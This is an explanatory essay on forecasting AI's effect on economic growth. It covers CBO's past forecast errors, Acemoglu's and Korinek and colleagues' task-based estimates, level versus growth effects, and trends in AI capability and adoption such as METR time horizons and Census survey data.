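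In the 1990s CBO at first revised its forecasts in the wrong direction, cutting its five-year growth projection from 2.8 percent in 1993 to 2.0 percent in 1996, just as growth was picking up. Its two-year forecasts from 1996 to 1999 were each about 2 points too low. In 1999 CBO noted that forecasters had been underestimating growth in recent years, yet it lowered its two-year forecast from 2.3 percent the year before to 2.0 percent for 1999 and 2000, when growth was 4.1 percent.

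CBO made the large revision in January 2000, roughly four years after productivity sped up, raising its two-year forecast to 3.2 percent. A recession began the next year and growth averaged only 2.5 percent. Some of the revision may also reflect new definitions. In late 1999 American statisticians began to count software as investment, and this and other changes raised measured growth for 1992 to 1998 by 0.4 percentage points a year. These changes could account for a third of the revision and about a fifth of the earlier two-year errors. In 2002 CBO still found it "too soon to draw unambiguous conclusions" about how much the new economy of computers and networks had contributed.

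Comparing forecasters would not have exposed the mistake, because their projections for 1996 to 2000 were close. CBO projected 2.0 percent, the private consensus was 2.2 percent, and the administration projected 2.3 percent. Long-run averages don't reveal it either, because a forecaster can have almost no bias over twenty years and still be wrong in the same direction for most of a decade. CBO's five-year projections from 1976 to 1996 were only 0.1 percentage points too high on average, because the overestimates of the 1970s offset the underestimates of the 1990s.

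Tabor argues that even forecasters who are doing their rational best, rather than being stubborn, can make such runs of errors when the structure of the economy is shifting. Someone who looks back over the whole period can see a pattern that nobody could have been sure of at the time.

### The case for expecting a return

The speed-up did not last. From 2006 to 2022, American output per hour grew by 1.4 percent a year, almost exactly the rate of the two decades before the boom. A forecaster who had assumed 1.5 percent from 1974 to 2022 would have been badly wrong for nine years and about right for the other forty. Those nine years left output per hour about 14 percent higher than forecast. But forecasters who adopted the faster trend then made the opposite mistake, and both CBO and the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, have tended to overpredict growth since 2000.

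Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers found a similar pattern across countries in 2014. They looked at episodes in which a country's output per person grew by more than 6 percent a year. The median episode lasted nine years, and median growth afterwards was 2.1 percent, close to the world average. Growth in one decade was a poor predictor of growth in the next, although forecasters routinely assumed it would continue. Pritchett and Summers doubted forecasts that China would keep growing at its old pace for decades, and China's growth has since slowed from over 7 percent a year to about 5.

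Successful companies fall back too. Makridakis (1995), in *Forecasting: Its Role and Value for Planning and Strategy*, followed up firms that a best-selling 1982 business book had praised as excellent. Ten years after the book's publication, only three of 33 still had above-average share prices relative to earnings. In 1984 IBM's chairman predicted that the computer maker's sales would double to $100 billion by 1990, which was below the $110 billion implied by its own trend. The company hired more than 100,000 people to prepare, but its sales in 1994 were $64 billion.

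These cases are strong evidence against extending a burst of fast growth in a single country or firm, but weaker evidence about AI. A poor country can grow quickly by adopting technology that already exists elsewhere, but it has less left to adopt as it catches up. A successful company attracts competitors. Neither process limits growth when frontier technology improves faster for everyone, because the average growth rate to which countries return would then rise. Pritchett and Summers showed that countries move back towards the world average, but not whether that average can change.

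People have also announced many breaks that never came. In 1938 the economist Alvin Hansen warned that slow population growth and a shortage of new industries might cause lasting stagnation in America, but the post-war boom followed. In 1964 a committee of scientists, economists and activists told President Johnson that automation was breaking the link between work and income, but American employment roughly doubled over the next 35 years. Nobody has counted all such announcements, and the wrong ones are easy to remember. Still, most forecasters did not foresee the productivity breaks that did come, after 1973 and in the mid-1990s, so confident announcements have been a poor guide to whether a break will happen.

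The record of past forecasts also supports assuming reversion. Since about 1980, CBO's forecasts of average growth have missed by 0.8 percentage points over five years and by 1.0 over two. The five-year forecasts are slightly more accurate because slumps and recoveries partly cancel out, as we would expect if growth usually returns to its average.

### Recognising an AI-driven break

CBO counts three shifts in productivity growth in the 75 years to 2022, each more than a percentage point a year. That implies about a 4 percent chance of a shift in any given year. At that rate, a single surprising year is probably noise, but a ten-year baseline has about a one in three chance of including at least one shift. An estimate from three events is rough, but it suggests that baselines are riskier than they look even without AI, and that a shift could raise or lower growth.

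How soon the growth figures would reveal a break depends mostly on its size. If the old average is known and yearly swings are independent, a rough rule is

years of data needed = (2 × typical yearly swing ÷ change in average growth)²

If annual growth typically varies by 2 percentage points around its average, it takes about 16 years of data to distinguish a 1-point rise in average growth from chance, and 64 years for a half-point rise. The 0.2 points that the OBR allows for AI would take 400 years to detect. Growth of 30 percent would be obvious in the first annual figure, but much of the change would already have happened by then.

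The rule also applies to the 1.2-point gap between the Trump administration's growth forecast and CBO's. It would take about eleven years of growth data to tell the two forecasts apart. The forecast in the White House's *The Year in Review and the Years Ahead* (2026) covers an eleven-year budget window, so the window could close before anyone can tell which was right.

Early figures are also unreliable. At the end of 2008, official data showed American output falling at an annual rate of 0.5 percent in the third quarter. Later revisions put the decline at 1.9 percent. A break in trend caused by AI would be even harder to identify while the boom in data-centre spending lasts.

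A forecaster with evidence about causes can revise a forecast before the average moves. In 1996 Alan Greenspan, then head of the Federal Reserve, suspected that the official figures understated productivity growth, because profits were rising while prices held steady, which was hard to reconcile with stagnant output per hour. He persuaded his colleagues not to raise interest rates, and he was right about productivity, although the Federal Reserve's growth forecasts stayed too low. Similar evidence about AI, from firms' costs and output rather than from national growth, could justify giving a break a probability higher than one in 25 a year and partly correcting a baseline before the growth data are conclusive.

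In its February outlook, CBO (2026) projects that potential output will grow by 2.1 percent a year to 2030, then by 1.8 percent a year from 2031 to 2036 because it expects productivity growth to slow. If AI has already raised the underlying growth rate and CBO has not allowed for this, its later outlooks will probably keep predicting a slowdown that does not happen.

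## How task models turn AI into a growth figure

If AI changed the trend in national growth, the change would take years to detect, so many economists start from individual tasks instead. They estimate how many tasks AI can do and how much it saves on each, then add up the savings. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, used this method to estimate that AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP) by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. In September 2026, a group that included the economists Anton Korinek and Charles Jones used a closely related method to describe a scenario in which the American economy is 32 percent larger in 2030 than it would be without AI.

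### Production as a set of tasks

A task-based model treats the economy's output as the result of many tasks, such as reviewing a contract, taking a patient's history or stocking a shelf. For each task, firms use a worker or a machine, whichever costs less. AI can automate a task, which moves it from labour to capital, or help a worker do it faster.

Suppose a firm pays a lawyer $100 to review a contract, and an AI system becomes able to do it for $64. The firm switches and saves $36, and the lawyer loses $100 of work. If the AI system cost $95, the firm would still switch and the lawyer would still lose $100, but the saving would be only $5. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call cases like the second "so-so" automation. How much richer a country becomes depends on the savings, while the shift of income from workers to owners of capital depends more on how many tasks move from workers to AI.

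To get from single tasks to the whole economy, economists use a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978. If a task accounts for 5 percent of all costs and becomes 10 percent cheaper, the economy can make the same output with about half a percent fewer resources, so TFP rises by about half a percent. The total gain is the sum of these savings across all tasks. The theorem assumes efficient markets and is accurate only when the savings are small.

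### Acemoglu's estimate

Acemoglu (2025), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, applies the theorem with three inputs:

TFP gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those that are profitable to automate × average cost saving

= 20% × 23% × 14.4% = 0.66%

The exposure figure comes from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who in 2023 had people and the language model GPT-4 judge which tasks such models could speed up. The 23 percent comes from a study of computer vision (systems that recognise what is in an image), and Acemoglu assumed a similar share would apply to other kinds of AI. Multiplying the two gives 4.6 percent of tasks.

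The cost saving is based on experiments with early language models. In the op-ed *Don't Believe the AI Hype*, Acemoglu cites Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, who tested ChatGPT on simple writing tasks, and Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, who studied an AI assistant for customer service workers. Together these studies suggested an average labour cost saving of 27 percent. Wages make up a little over half of the cost of the tasks, so the saving in total cost is 14.4 percent. The blog post *Sci-fi economics* (2024) points out that the customer service study used a very early model, and that the best models were far better by 2024. The experiments measured how much AI helped people with their work and provide no evidence about systems that complete long assignments alone.

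The table changes one input at a time to an extreme value, then all three at once. The 62 percent is the share of American workers in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work).

| Case | Tasks exposed | Profitable to automate | Cost saving | TFP gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 20% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| All cognitive work is exposed | 62% | 23% | 14.4% | 2.1% |
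| AI does the work with no labour cost | 20% | 23% | 53% | 2.5% |
| Every exposed task is profitable | 20% | 100% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| All three | 62% | 100% | 53% | 33% |

Doubling any input doubles the estimated gain, so the most important input is the one with the most room to grow, the share of tasks that are profitable to automate. That share could more than quadruple, but it also has the weakest evidence, which comes from a different technology. Raising any one input alone does not lift the gain above 3 percent over ten years. A large gain requires all three inputs to be large together, and Hulten's theorem is only a rough guide for a gain of 33 percent.

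Acemoglu thought that even 0.66 percent might be too high, because the early experiments covered tasks that AI finds easy to learn. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) describes an easy task, such as computing a tax return, as one with a clear measure of success and a simple path to it. A hard task, such as finding the cause of a patient's cough, depends on context, and it may be unclear afterwards whether anyone did it well. Korinek treats difficulty as a continuous scale, with AI systems handling harder tasks as they improve. On that view, the model's inputs will rise over time, and measurements from 2023 are weak evidence of their values in 2033.

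The estimate also measures TFP rather than output. Cheaper tasks attract investment in computers and software, which raises output further. *Sci-fi economics* argues that Acemoglu dismisses this effect too easily, but praises his paper for making its assumptions explicit enough for others to dispute.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, model the effects of this investment along with those on wages and jobs. The Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the AI company Anthropic, published the paper. Its approximation for the TFP gain is close to Acemoglu's:

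TFP gain ≈ labour share × share of tasks AI can affect × share of those done with AI × gain per task

In the middle scenario, this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 3.2 percent. The 0.45 is the gain per task, expressed as a logarithm, and it means that each task becomes 36 percent cheaper, as in the contract example.

Korinek and colleagues add three features that economists often leave out of simpler estimates:

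- **Tasks are poor substitutes for one another.** The elasticity of substitution across tasks is 0.5, so when a task becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to others, people buy only about 5 percent more of it. Spending shifts towards the tasks that AI has not made cheaper, which limits the total gain.
- **Capital is slow to arrive.** Investors supply 3 percent more capital for each 1 percent rise in what it earns. Until enough data centres exist, their owners keep part of the gain that would otherwise go to wages.
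- **Displaced workers have to search for jobs.** AI affects only cognitive occupations, so some of their workers must move to jobs such as nursing assistance or construction. Their search outside their old group is much less effective than inside it, and cognitive wages close only half of the gap to the market-clearing level each year.

All three scenarios start from the estimate that, in mid-2026, AI could affect 14 percent of tasks and people used it for a tenth of those. The scenarios diverge mostly after 2027.

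| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inputs for 2030** | | | |
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Rise in productivity on each | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **Results for 2030** | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
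| GDP growth that year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

In the extreme scenario, TFP is only 13 percent higher than without AI, but the capital stock is 56 percent larger. The growth accounting formula behind economic baselines implies that the extra capital raises output by roughly another 20 percent, while higher unemployment lowers output slightly.

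Almost none of the gain goes to workers as a group. Compared with a scenario without AI, total labour income is 0.5 percent higher and capital income is 81 percent higher. Cognitive workers' wages are 11.5 percent lower, while wages in other occupations are 34 percent higher because labour there has become scarce relative to everything else. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would restore cognitive workers' income, and they know of no precedent for transfers on that scale in response to a new technology.

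The scenarios have no probabilities attached and are not presented as predictions. The extreme scenario requires AI's share of all tasks to rise from 1.4 percent to 30 percent in three and a half years, about a twentyfold increase. AI adoption has been fast, but earlier technologies usually took decades to spread.

### Inputs and machinery

Acemoglu's inputs are almost the same as those of the modest scenario. Both have 20 percent of tasks exposed. Acemoglu has 23 percent of those automated, with a labour saving of 27 percent, compared with 20 percent and 26 percent in the modest scenario. The modest scenario's TFP gain is 0.7 percent by 2030, while Acemoglu's is 0.66 percent over a decade. With Acemoglu's inputs, the newer model would produce his result plus some investment.

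Moving from the modest to the extreme scenario multiplies the tasks AI can affect by 2.5, its use in those tasks by 3 and the gain on each by about 2.7. Together, these increases make the TFP gain about 20 times larger, and no single one accounts for most of the difference.

Changing the model's other assumptions affects output less. If capital responds only a third as strongly as the paper assumes, GDP in the extreme scenario is 21 percent higher than without AI. If investors supply unlimited capital at an unchanged return, it is 43 percent higher. The GDP gain stays between 29 and 37 percent whether cognitive wages are fully flexible or very rigid. The paper keeps the elasticity across tasks at 0.5 throughout, although published estimates range from below one to above one. Setting it to one in the paper's TFP formula would raise the TFP gain in the extreme scenario from 13 to about 16 percent.

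Equilibrium models can therefore forecast fast growth. In this one, firms always choose the cheaper input, prices adjust to balance supply and demand for capital, and the economy without AI is on a balanced growth path of 2 percent a year. The model still produces growth of 15 percent a year when the share of tasks affected by AI and the saving on each are large enough. Critics who object to equilibrium as such would do better to examine those two assumptions.

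The modelling assumptions matter more for forecasts of who benefits from AI than for forecasts of GDP. They can even determine whether average wages rise or fall. In the extreme scenario, the average wage is 9 percent lower than without AI if capital is scarce and 30 percent higher if it is unlimited. The assumption about wage rigidity determines whether cognitive workers lose pay or jobs. With fully flexible wages, their pay falls by 42 percent and only 2.6 percent of them are unemployed, while with very rigid wages their pay rises slightly and 24 percent are unemployed.

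### Where the inputs come from

The inputs for 2030 are assumptions, and even the present values are uncertain. The estimate that AI can affect 14 percent of tasks comes from data on how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which is a proxy for AI use in general. Korinek and colleagues consider the estimate conservative because it excludes tasks for which people rarely use Claude and counts assistance at half weight.

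Estimates of the gain per task vary most. Field trials and data from leading firms suggest AI raises productivity on a task by about 35 to 57 percent. An estimate based on conversations with Claude suggests Claude makes people about five times as productive. People probably bring Claude the tasks where it helps most, so the higher figure may not apply to work in general. But field trials take time to run and publish, so they describe older systems.

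To compare the scenarios with public expectations, the authors surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. They asked when AI would match skilled professionals at eight tasks, how widely people would use it, how much time it saves, whether it would replace workers or help them, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation. Opinions differed widely, with 39 percent expecting AI to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2030 and 40 percent saying it never would. About 30 percent thought AI saves no time even on a task that suits it.

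The authors then ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who had answered all five questions with 2030 as the date. In the median result, GDP is 8.6 percent higher than it would be without AI, which is close to the substantial scenario. The middle half of the results runs from 3 to 19 percent. Nobody in the survey forecast GDP, so these figures combine the public's views on AI with the authors' views on the economy. For settings they had not asked about, such as the number of new tasks for people, the authors used the values from the substantial scenario.

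The wording of the questions also makes a large difference. The median respondent expected AI to handle six of the eight tasks by 2030, which the authors convert to 71 percent of knowledge work. But when people in cognitive occupations were asked about their own jobs, their median answer was that AI would be able to do tasks taking up 27 percent of their hours. If that figure replaced the 71 percent and the other median answers stayed the same, the approximate TFP gain would fall from about 4.6 to 1.8 percent. People may underestimate how exposed their own work is, or the eight listed tasks may be easier to automate than most of their work, but the survey results can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

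### What the model leaves out

Korinek and colleagues list the main omissions themselves, and these do not all push the results in one direction.

The model includes no advances in robotics, which is largely why it stops in 2030. Capable robots would raise output further, but they would also take over physical work. The 34 percent rise in wages outside cognitive occupations depends on people still being needed in those jobs, so robots could leave displaced workers without other jobs to move into.

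The model also leaves out slumps in demand. If nearly a fifth of cognitive workers lost their jobs, they would spend less, and the firms that sell to them might lay off workers in turn. Without this feedback, the model's unemployment figures for the extreme scenario may be too low. The model doesn't include business cycles or financial disruption, though a collapse in AI share prices could cut off the investment that supplies much of the growth. It also omits catastrophes caused by AI and political reactions to mass unemployment.

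The last important omission is feedback from research to automation. In the model, the economy spends a fixed share of GDP on research, so if GDP is 32 percent higher, the research budget is too. More research speeds up the discovery of ideas, but ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out. If the larger budget lasted, it would eventually raise the stock of ideas by about 10 percent, but most of that gain would take decades. By 2030 the stock is only 0.6 percent higher.

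None of these ideas makes AI itself better. A forecaster who expects AI systems to speed up AI research has to enter a larger gain per task by hand, and the model can't be used to check whether that gain is consistent with the research it describes. The authors say their figure for the effect on innovation is probably a lower bound. The finding that research adds little by 2030 therefore shows how slowly a bigger research budget produces results, and isn't evidence about whether AI can improve itself.

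### A higher level or faster growth

A level effect moves output to a higher path, after which growth returns to its old rate, while a growth effect permanently raises the growth rate. Suppose one version of AI raises output by 10 percent over ten years and then adds nothing, while another permanently raises growth from 2 to 3 percent. After ten years, output is about 10 percent higher in both cases, so ten-year totals alone can't be used to tell them apart. After thirty years, output is still 10 percent higher in the first case but 34 percent higher in the second.

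Commentators often confuse ten-year totals with annual rates. AI Frontiers describes a 25-fold difference between Acemoglu's estimate, which it gives as 0.71 percent, and an earlier scenario of Korinek's with 18 percent growth. But the 0.71 percent is a total over ten years, while the 18 percent is an annual rate. AI adds about 0.07 percentage points a year in Acemoglu's estimate and 16 in Korinek's scenario, a ratio of more than 200 to one, even before allowing for the difference between TFP and GDP.

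Most task-based estimates give a level effect, because they add up savings on a fixed set of tasks. Once AI has taken over all the tasks it will take over and cut their costs as far as it can, the savings stop growing.

This is true even of the extreme scenario, despite its growth of 15 percent. The paper's projections stop at 2030, but its equations imply a ceiling. If AI did all cognitive work at no cost, and investors supplied unlimited capital at today's return, people would still have to do the physical tasks. Output per worker would level off at about seven times what it would have been without AI, apart from the slow gains from research. At the 2030 pace, the economy would reach that level in about twelve more years. A level effect can therefore look like explosive growth for over a decade, and the distinction might reasonably not matter to people living through it.

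Economists disagree about whether the return to normal growth is a finding or an assumption. Those who expect it point to the steady growth that followed earlier technologies, as AI Frontiers notes. Critics reply that none of those technologies could do research.

Critics are right that task-based estimates assume, rather than show, that AI will not raise growth permanently. The estimates add up one-time savings, and such a sum cannot produce a lasting rise in growth, whatever data go into it. The steady 2 percent growth of the past century is evidence for the assumption, but it comes from outside the model and is weaker than it looks. That growth came from many technologies arriving one after another, each giving output a one-time boost. AI would raise growth permanently if it made later technologies arrive faster.

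The research equation in Korinek and colleagues shows how demanding that is. In the long run,

growth of ideas = growth of research input ÷ 2.86

Without AI, research input grows by 4.8 percent a year and ideas by 1.67 percent. If AI doubled research input once, ideas would at first grow twice as fast, but their growth would then return to its earlier rate. The stock of ideas would end up about 27 percent higher than without AI, which is another level effect. To keep ideas growing at 5 percent a year, research input would have to grow by more than 14 percent every year. The number of human researchers could not grow that fast for long. The number of AI researchers might, if computing power and model quality kept improving, and whether it did would then depend on how much AI research improved AI itself.

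AI Frontiers suggests watching whether research output begins to rise with spending on computing rather than with the number of researchers. In May 2026 it found faster work in some fields, such as protein structure prediction, but no clear change in US patents per researcher. Patents lag research, so any contribution from the latest models would take time to appear in that measure.

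## Which trend to extend: output, capability or adoption

A task model needs estimates of what AI will be able to do in a few years and how much people will use it. Forecasters often get these estimates by extending a trend, which is cautious for some trends but not others. A forecaster who extends the growth of American output per person expects the country to be slightly richer in two years, but one who extends the length of task that AI models can complete expects them to handle projects that would take a skilled person two years.

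### Output, capability and adoption two years ahead

If US output per person keeps growing at its long-run rate of 2 percent a year, it will be about 4 percent higher in two years.

The best-known series for AI capability comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR gives models and skilled people the same software tasks and records how long the people take. It then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to that human time. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than the model's working time, since models usually finish several times faster than people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that a model does not have a 50 percent chance on every task of that length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of a little over two hours. On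 tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the series in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would double about 6.7 times in two years (24 ÷ 3.6) and grow about 100-fold, from one week to 100 weeks, or roughly two working years.

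The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models. It assumes that

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Because C and D are on one scale, a hard new benchmark can take over when models have mastered an old one. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's own version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, as *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports. Two more years would add 28 to 33 points.

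The US Census Bureau measures AI adoption by regularly asking a large sample of firms whether they use AI. About 4 percent said yes in late 2023, and about 9 percent did two years later. The Bureau then widened the question from producing goods and services to any part of the business, and the share roughly doubled. On the new question, it rose from 18 to 22 percent in about eight months. If it kept rising 4 points every eight months, it would reach 22 + (3 × 4) = 34 percent after two years.

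| Series | Recent rate | After two more years |
|---|---|---|
| US output per person | 2% a year | 4% higher |
| METR's 50 percent time horizon | Doubles every 3.6 months | About 100 times longer |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 14 to 16.4 points a year | 28 to 33 points higher |
| US firms using AI | 6 points a year | 34% of firms |

All four trends could continue at once, because they measure different things. Output covers the whole economy, including rents and haircuts. The time horizon measures how the best models perform on software tasks. The Census Bureau counts a firm as a user whether one employee drafts emails with a chatbot or AI agents do half the work. A forecaster still needs a task model to predict output from the time horizon.

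People tend to choose the series that suits their view. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania, a commentator who considers AI a normal technology, writes that people like him prefer market indicators. A critic he quotes responds by citing METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

### How far back to look

The Hudson Institute gives the example of a country whose economy grew by 2 percent a year for a long time, then by 6 percent a year for the past ten years. Over the next twenty years, the economy would grow by about half at the old rate and more than triple at the new one. The growth figures alone aren't enough to choose between the two rates, because the choice depends on why growth sped up. Catch-up growth usually fades, while growth from a more fundamental change may last.

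AI capability trends have the same problem on a much shorter timescale. In January, METR (2026) published three doubling times, each measured from a different starting year. The table applies them to a horizon of one working week.

| Models included | Doubling time | Increase in two years | One week becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 13-fold | 13 weeks |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 48-fold | 48 weeks |
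| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 302-fold | 302 weeks |

The results all come from one dataset, yet they range from three months of work to more than six working years. Statistical uncertainty widens the spread further. For models since 2023, METR's range for the doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which implies a 113-fold increase over two years at the fast end and a 23-fold increase at the slow end.

*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January figures, estimated recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once developers were already using much of their computing power for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and could no longer raise that share quickly. The November update shows no slowdown yet, since its doubling time of 3.6 months also amounts to tenfold growth a year.

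Looking at a shorter period can also create an apparent acceleration. In November 2026 METR reported that Anthropic's own index of its models' capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caution that growth may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the graph and found that a one-time jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also fitted well. The two readings agree about the past year but give different forecasts, because a one-time jump would not recur.

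The case for fitting the trend to the longest run of US data is strong. In 1995 Charles Jones imagined an economist in 1929 who fitted a constant growth rate to US output per person since 1880 and extended it to 1987. The forecast would have been wrong by only about 5 percent, despite the Depression, a world war and the arrival of the computer.

World output over thousands of years looks quite different. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, fitted a model to estimates going back to 10,000 BCE. Leaving out random shocks and a minor term, it says that

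growth rate = s × (output)^B

where s is a constant. If B is zero, growth is steady, as in the American record. If B is above zero, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. Roodman estimated B at a little over one half. Take B as exactly one half and present growth as 3 percent. Each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by 41 percent, so the first doubling takes about 20 years, the next 14, the next 10 and the next 7. The intervals shrink so quickly that their sum is finite, and output reaches infinity after

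1 ÷ (B × growth rate) = 1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.03) = 67 years

Roodman's full model gave a much earlier median date, 2047. The simple formula would reach infinity that soon after 2020 only if the world economy were already growing by about 7 percent a year, but it is growing by about 3 percent. Roodman acknowledged that the economy has fallen behind the curve because growth has slowed since about 1970.

Infinite output is impossible, so the model must fail before its end date, but we can't tell from the fit when that will happen. The fit does show that growth has been steady only for the last century or two. For most of history, world output grew by a small fraction of a percent a year, and a forecaster in 1700 who extended the trend of the previous thousand years would have missed the Industrial Revolution.

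The ancient data can't support much more than that. Researchers estimate early output by multiplying estimated population by an assumed income close to subsistence, so the early part of the curve mostly reflects population guesses. For 10,000 BCE, those guesses range from about one million people to ten million. The figures would also fit a few separate eras of steady growth, as in a model Robin Hanson proposed in 2000, where output doubled about every 900 years under farming and far faster under industry. In Hanson's model, growth jumps when a new era begins, and a smooth curve through the jumps can't reliably date the next one. Roodman's work is a good reason not to dismiss faster growth as unprecedented, but it gives little support for expecting it in 2047.

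### Straight lines and the choice of scale

Changing the axes can often make a curve look straight. METR's horizons lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic axis, where each step is a doubling, while the ECI rises in a roughly straight line on an ordinary axis. The same models are improving exponentially on one measure and linearly on the other. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam gives the rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds four times in five. At that rate, 28 to 33 more points would multiply the horizon by roughly 50 to 95.

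*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has a true unit like the degree Celsius, which is always the same increase in temperature. For example, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

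GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of under 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes. The best models crossed the easy stretch between those two releases, which may explain some of the fast growth measured since 2023. It can't explain all of it, because Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes in November 2025. That is 2.4 doublings in nine months, or one every 113 days, in a range where Fithian found no flat stretch.

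Forecasters also have to decide whether growth will level off. When METR compared curves on data up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR did not use an S-curve, which starts like an exponential and flattens towards a ceiling, because it had seen no slowdown. Without a slowdown in the data, tiny differences lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

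No more than 100 percent of firms can adopt AI. This limit hardly matters over two years, when the Census share would reach 34 percent on a straight line, 37 percent on an S-curve, and 40 percent with constant percentage growth. Over six years, the straight line gives 58 percent, the S-curve 73 percent, and constant percentage growth 134 percent, which is impossible.

### What the measures miss

METR considered time horizons above 16 hours unreliable on the tasks it used until November. That set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. The November update added much longer tasks, but most of their human times are estimates too. The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR added 73 tasks and removed 15 in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although the models were largely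 the same.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much errors in the human times matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift all the horizons by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. With a doubling every 3.6 months, this would change the date at which models reach any given horizon by about four months. An error that grew with task length would matter more. This could have happened if METR timed its most skilled people on the hardest tasks, and ErnestScribbler could not rule it out.

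Ordinary benchmarks have a shorter useful life because they can't measure further progress once models score close to 100 percent. A forecaster who extends the flattening curve will predict a slowdown that may not exist. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models under human direction, estimates that leading benchmarks usually saturate within two years.

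Output statistics also have gaps. A free chatbot adds little to measured output beyond any advertising it carries, however useful people find it. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked Americans in 2017 how much money they would need to go without search engines for a year, and the median answer was about $17,500. Almost none of that value appears in GDP. Falling prices can also distort the statistics. If the price of a contract review drops from $100 to $64 and people buy the same number, spending falls by 36 percent, and statisticians who miss the price cut will record that as a fall in output.

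But these gaps existed before AI, and they distort measured growth only if they widen. In 2017, Chad Syverson found far too little unmeasured digital value to explain America's productivity slowdown after 2004. Free services could leave a few tenths of a percentage point of growth from AI unmeasured, but not 30 percent a year, and governments can't tax value that nobody pays for.

### Why capability may not show up in output

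In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish improvements in AI methods from the products companies build with them, and both from the slow process of people and organisations changing how they work. Only the methods improve at the pace shown in capability charts. Factories could buy electric motors in the 1880s, but the large productivity gains came in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their plants around the motors. Hospitals face a similar delay with AI that reads scans, which, according to AI Frontiers, has to satisfy device regulators, insurers and malpractice law.

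The opposing argument is that those technologies required companies to reorganise because they replaced only part of what a worker did. An AI system able to do a whole job remotely could use the same email, software and instructions as the person it replaced. A company can take on a new employee within weeks without redesigning itself, and software needs no new wiring. AI Frontiers adds that AI might speed up its own adoption by doing the compliance work that slows it. New firms that rely on AI from the start could also undercut those that wait.

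This argument is sound for a system that can do the whole job, so the dispute is about how close present systems are to that. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can check the answers, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to score. In the November update, METR asked models to design AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised. But the models are improving at this too. METR rated the newest "borderline above the bar", up from clearly below it a year earlier.

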